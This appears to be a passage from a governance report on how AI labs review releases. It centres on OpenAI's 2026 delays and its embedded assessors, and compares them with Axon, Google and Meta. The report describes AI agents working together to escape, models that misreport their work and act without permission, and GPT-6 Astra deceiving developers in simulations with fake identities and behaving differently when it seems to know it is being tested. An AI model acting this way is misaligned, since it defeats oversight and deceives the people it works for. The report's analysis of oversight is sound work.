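| What comes before it? | Staff reports on planned releases, plus any deeper tests it requests | Staff reports and briefings, plus what the chair learns from the company's board | Seats on the company's board |
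| Does it advise or decide? | It advises | It can require safeguards or halt a release | It appoints and removes four of seven directors |
| Who can overrule it or change its powers? | The chief executive or his delegate can overrule it | The Foundation must warn California's attorney general before important changes to its authority | Changes need substantial agreement from several parties |
| What does the public learn? | Test results and reasons for major releases, but not necessarily the group's advice | Its proceedings are confidential, though the company must report yearly on its mission | The prospectus describes the voting structure but does not make clear who has the final say on releases |

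## What AI developers' reviewers have approved, delayed or refused

OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release, but the public doesn't know whether it ever has. The Associated Press asked the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, in November 2025, and he declined to answer because the committee's proceedings are confidential, according to The Independent. He said the agreements with California and Delaware largely confirmed powers the committee already had, so it could apparently have halted a release at any time in the previous year. OpenAI does not seem to have published since then how many proposals reached the committee or how many it approved.

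Microsoft and Google have disclosed a little more about their internal reviews. Microsoft's 2024 transparency report on responsible AI stated that the team reviewing sensitive uses had received more than 900 cases since 2019, about 300 of them in 2023, but gave no refusal rate. Google has mostly published examples. Microsoft refused a Californian police agency that wanted facial recognition in officers' cars and body cameras, and Google's cloud business refused a financial firm that wanted AI to help decide who should get loans. These refusals are weak evidence of what either company's reviewers would do about a major release, because holding back a main product could cost the company far more than losing one sale.

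Some important decisions may never reach a review body as proposals. Not For Private Gain lists several that OpenAI employees made around the Hugging Face attack in July 2026: how to test a model of unknown ability, how to supervise it, what to do when they found models working together to escape, and how soon to resume testing after a partial fix. The campaign argues that OpenAI's commitments to the attorneys general cover exactly these decisions, so the nonprofit must answer for them. If nobody asked the committee about them, its approval rate would not include them.

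Most of what the public learns comes from the companies, which have more reason to announce a release they stopped than a warning they overruled. Suppose reviewers object to ten releases and management overrules nine of the objections. If the company announces only the one it accepted, its reviewers will seem to get their way every time. Companies may also not disclose failures. NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reported that independent researchers had found further incidents in which OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) went rogue. The researchers said OpenAI had known about these incidents and not disclosed them.

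### What OpenAI held back in 2026

OpenAI did make several delays and cancellations public in 2026.

| When | What OpenAI held back | What it did next |
|---|---|---|
| March | An "adult mode" for ChatGPT, with erotic content for users who had proved their age | Shelved it indefinitely |
| August | Some training of its latest models | Restarted its largest planned run on 28 August |
| Early September | The most advanced cybersecurity features of GPT-6 Astra | Released the model on 3 September and limited those features to selected testers |
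| Late September | Training of its most advanced models | Promised to resume only when confident of additional safeguards |
| 28 September | GPT-6.1 Astra | Kept the underlying model to build later versions |

Adult mode is the clearest case of advisers opposing a plan that management had announced. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promoted the feature the previous October, and the company's advisory council on wellbeing unanimously warned against launching it. Circlo, a technology site, reported that the advisers feared users would become unhealthily attached to the chatbot and also raised concerns about child safety and mental health. It attributed the feature's cancellation partly to these objections. But OpenAI also had unsolved technical problems, faced lawsuits over deaths and mental health crises, and was shifting its attention from consumers to business customers, so it might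 have cancelled the feature even without the advisers' objections.

The August pause came after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI said it stopped one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It said Astra had not taken part in the attack. It also said its later tests suggested that its safeguards for released products would have prevented the attack, but it strengthened them anyway.

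GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest danger level in its policy. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the model can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the extra safety work was meant to stop malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model. In an approval rate, this release would count the same as one approved without extra safety work.

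### Who stopped GPT-6.1 Astra?

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but the Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that the company would not. The model was better than its predecessor at finishing demanding tasks without help, but it did worse on tests of alignment, meaning whether a model does what people want. It was less honest with users about what it had and had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools when this might be unsafe.

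Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told CBS News that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and reporting its work to the user (*OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). Jain described a trade-off, because a model that is too careful about its limits may give up as soon as a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less prone to giving up in this way than earlier models.

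Beaumont wrote in the Associated Press article *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* that OpenAI's researchers had voiced the concerns. The objections therefore seem to have come from staff, after the model had been trained and tested but before its release. The reports attribute the decision to the company and do not name the person who made it. Neither CBS News nor Beaumont mentioned the Safety and Security Committee or the Safety Advisory Group.

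Either body may still have acted, since the committee keeps its proceedings confidential and the policy gives the advisory group a role in reviewing releases. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported Paul Christiano's appointment to the committee on 9 September, less than three weeks before the decision, but no report connects him to that decision.

If the committee refused the model, its approval rate would fall, but if staff stopped the model before the committee saw it, the rate would not change.

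### Review, choice or pressure

There is good evidence that the tests mattered. OpenAI named specific faults when it could have presented the model's greater persistence as an improvement. The decision was also expensive, coming a day before the company's annual conference for software developers, where it has often shown new products, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, expected people to call the announcement a publicity stunt, but noted that investors were reacting badly to talk of unsafe models.

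It is much less clear that a review body restrained management. Nobody has reported that Altman wanted to release the model and someone stopped him. Jain is part of the company's management, and Jackson describes the decision as "seemingly unilateral". If the staff's results persuaded Altman, internal testing worked, but this did not test the committee's independence, which would require a model that management wanted to release and the committee did not.

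OpenAI was also under heavy public pressure. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Four days later Altman endorsed a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow AI development. He also delayed OpenAI's public share sale until 2027, citing safety. In late September the company disclosed that its agents had accessed United States government websites, and it paused training of its most advanced models. It announced the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra the day before technology executives were due to meet President Trump.

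OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra 25 days before it held back GPT-6.1. On the day the company held back the later model, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than previous OpenAI models. For example, it created fake identities to deceive software developers. The institute noted that the model often seemed to know it was in a simulation, which makes the result harder to interpret.

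OpenAI may have raised its standard in September because of the pressure, but a fixed rule that each model must be at least as well aligned as the last would have produced the same two decisions, since GPT-6.1 scored worse than GPT-6 on alignment. Jain's statement gave no minimum score. A threshold written down before the tests would help show which explanation is right, as would minutes recording who argued for what.

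Pressure can also make review more effective. In Chemmanur and Fedaseyeu's model, bad public news makes directors more willing to report private doubts. OpenAI's safety staff may likewise have found it easier to object after a summer of incidents, and managers may have found it harder to ignore their objections. The case best fits a decision by management, based on its own staff's tests, at a time when a bad release would have been unusually damaging.

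Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, called the delay a good decision in an interview for NPR's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026). But she doubted that any developer with a competitor close behind could be trusted to judge risks as the public would want. Jackson argues that governments, not companies, should decide whether such models are safe enough to release. He points out that Anthropic might take advantage of OpenAI's delay, and that companies further behind have even more reason to hurry.

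### Axon's drone and Google's nine-day council

Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, set up an ethics board of outside experts in 2018. The next year the board advised against putting facial recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed not to. In 2022 Axon asked the board about a small trial in which police would use drones armed with Tasers, and the board voted eight to four against it.

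Weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it was developing Taser drones to stop mass shootings. This was a much bigger plan than the trial the board had rejected. Within days Axon paused the project and nine board members resigned.

The board could only advise, so its vote did not stop the announcement. The pause followed a public outcry in which the board's opposition was widely reported. If Axon had kept the vote secret, or if members had feared for their income, the same eight votes might have had little effect. The company's earlier agreement on facial recognition did not last either. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras that used the technology.

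Google's external AI council never met, so it has no record of decisions. The company announced eight members on 26 March 2019 and planned four meetings that year to discuss difficult questions about AI. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition to remove one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigration. Another member withdrew. Google dissolved the council on 4 April.

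Google set up the council to advise it and chose every member. Protesters objected to who the members were, not to anything the council had approved. A company that wants outside reviewers has to find people its staff and the public will accept, and Google's choice of a politically mixed group was not enough. A panel whose members all agreed with the protesters might have lasted longer without being any more independent of Google.

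### OpenAI's outside assessors

In September 2026, Altman endorsed Amodei's call and promised to match Anthropic's pledge to let independent evaluators work inside the company. He said they would have "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would send staff. The evaluators can investigate and publish, but no release depends on their approval.

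| Assessor | What it will examine | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, where a model learns by trial and reward | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, and no publication of results about models used only inside OpenAI |
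| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

The assessors will see material that outsiders normally can't, including unreleased models and some training data. The terms also improve on some earlier ones. In June, METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post on another model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Under the new agreement with Apollo, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work in public as essential to the deal. Transluce's announcement, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, also describes the conditions its staff would work under.

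OpenAI controls much of assessors' access to its employees. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, reported that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of an assessor's team and chooses which staff they may speak to. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

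A list of approved employees could leave out everyone who knows about a problem, even if OpenAI didn't intend to hide it. Suppose ten of 500 employees know about a serious fault, and OpenAI approves 40 of the 500 at random. There is a 43% chance that the list includes none of the ten. The chance is probably higher if the company picks people who are comfortable with its practices.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal Slack messages, where they might learn what worries the staff. She said employees help outsiders find their blind spots.

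In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but objected that none of them would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. OpenAI acknowledged that the agreed work was narrower than the broad survey of misaligned behaviour METR had proposed. OpenAI and METR had also agreed in principle on a second study, of the systems that monitor models, but not on its scope.

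Some of the sharpest criticism came from three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired, ostensibly for improperly sharing information while working with outsiders. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. Another, Mikita Balesni, recalled seeing auditors negotiate for slightly more access even though Altman had already promised much more. The three have a grievance against OpenAI, but the published terms support their main point. Their dismissal may also make other employees more cautious about what they tell the assessors.

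OpenAI replied that there were no standards yet for this kind of assessment and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. A spokesperson said assessors could ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving access to the tools and models that mattered most for checking its safety claims.

A company has some good reasons to limit access. Internal messages contain personal information and trade secrets, and someone who stole an unreleased model could do great harm with it. But *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, argues that placing evaluators inside a developer allows deeper access under stronger security. It recommends continuous assessments, detailed reports at least every quarter, and a clear way to escalate serious concerns. A pilot of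 six weeks or four months is not continuous, though OpenAI plans further phases.

Those further phases could make assessors cautious. OpenAI and Transluce plan to start a second study of about eight weeks in early 2027, with broader access and information on how test results affect release decisions. An assessor that wants such a study has some reason not to upset the company that can offer it. In Gujarat, auditors reported far more accurately when outsiders assigned them, paid them and re-checked their work, whereas OpenAI chose its assessors and agreed terms with each. Still, these organisations depend on their reputations much more openly than the Indian auditors did, and anyone can read what they publish. Goodfire also turned down an acquisition by OpenAI worth more than $5 billion, according to a report that thezvi cites.

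ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that California sued OpenAI the same week the company offered this access, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. OpenAI said the assessments would help it meet its commitments under a voluntary accord with the White House.

### Meta's Oversight Board chooses its cases

The Oversight Board at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has a record that looks very different. The board decides whether the company was right to remove particular posts or leave them up. Meta picked the board's first co-chairs and pays for it through a trust. Users and Meta can both send it cases, but the board decides which to take. Meta must carry out the board's rulings on individual posts, but does not have to follow its wider policy recommendations.

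The board overturned about three-quarters of the decisions it ruled on in 2022 and about 90% in 2023. No other body described here refuses nearly as often. The surveillance court's judges fully or partly denied 7% of proposals in their most critical recent year.

These percentages are poor evidence of how often Meta is wrong. Users sent the board nearly 400,000 appeals in 2023, and it published about 50 decisions. It looks for cases that are difficult or could affect many users, and has little reason to spend months confirming that Meta correctly removed an obvious scam. Even if Meta were wrong in only 5% of appeals, every case the board decided could be one of those mistakes. A board that controls its own agenda can raise its overturn rate by leaving out decisions that would obviously stand, whereas an executive who controls the agenda can lower the rejection rate by withholding proposals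 that would fail.

The board's way of counting also raises its reversal rate. When the board considers taking a case, Meta reviews the post again and sometimes admits a mistake. In 2023 the board began publishing short rulings on some of these cases, and it counts them as reversals even though Meta no longer defends its original decision.

Suppose Meta's Oversight Board publishes 60 rulings. Meta had already conceded its error in 35 of the cases, and the board overturns Meta's decision in 15 of the other 25. Counting the concessions, the overturn rate is 83%, but the board disagreed with Meta's final position in only 60% of the cases still in dispute. The concessions matter to users who get their posts back, and Meta might not have reconsidered if the board had not asked, but they do not show that the board is willing to defy the company. To estimate how often Meta gets decisions wrong, the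 board would have to review a random sample of them.

Meta also rarely loses much by restoring a post, whereas a developer that cancels an AI model can lose months of work and many customers. The Oversight Board argued that AI needs outside oversight in *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026), an open letter to the people who build AI. The board's own method would need changes before it could work for new models, because it usually rules after Meta has acted. That is tolerable when the company can put a post back, but a panel that found a model dangerous weeks after its release might be too late to prevent the harm.
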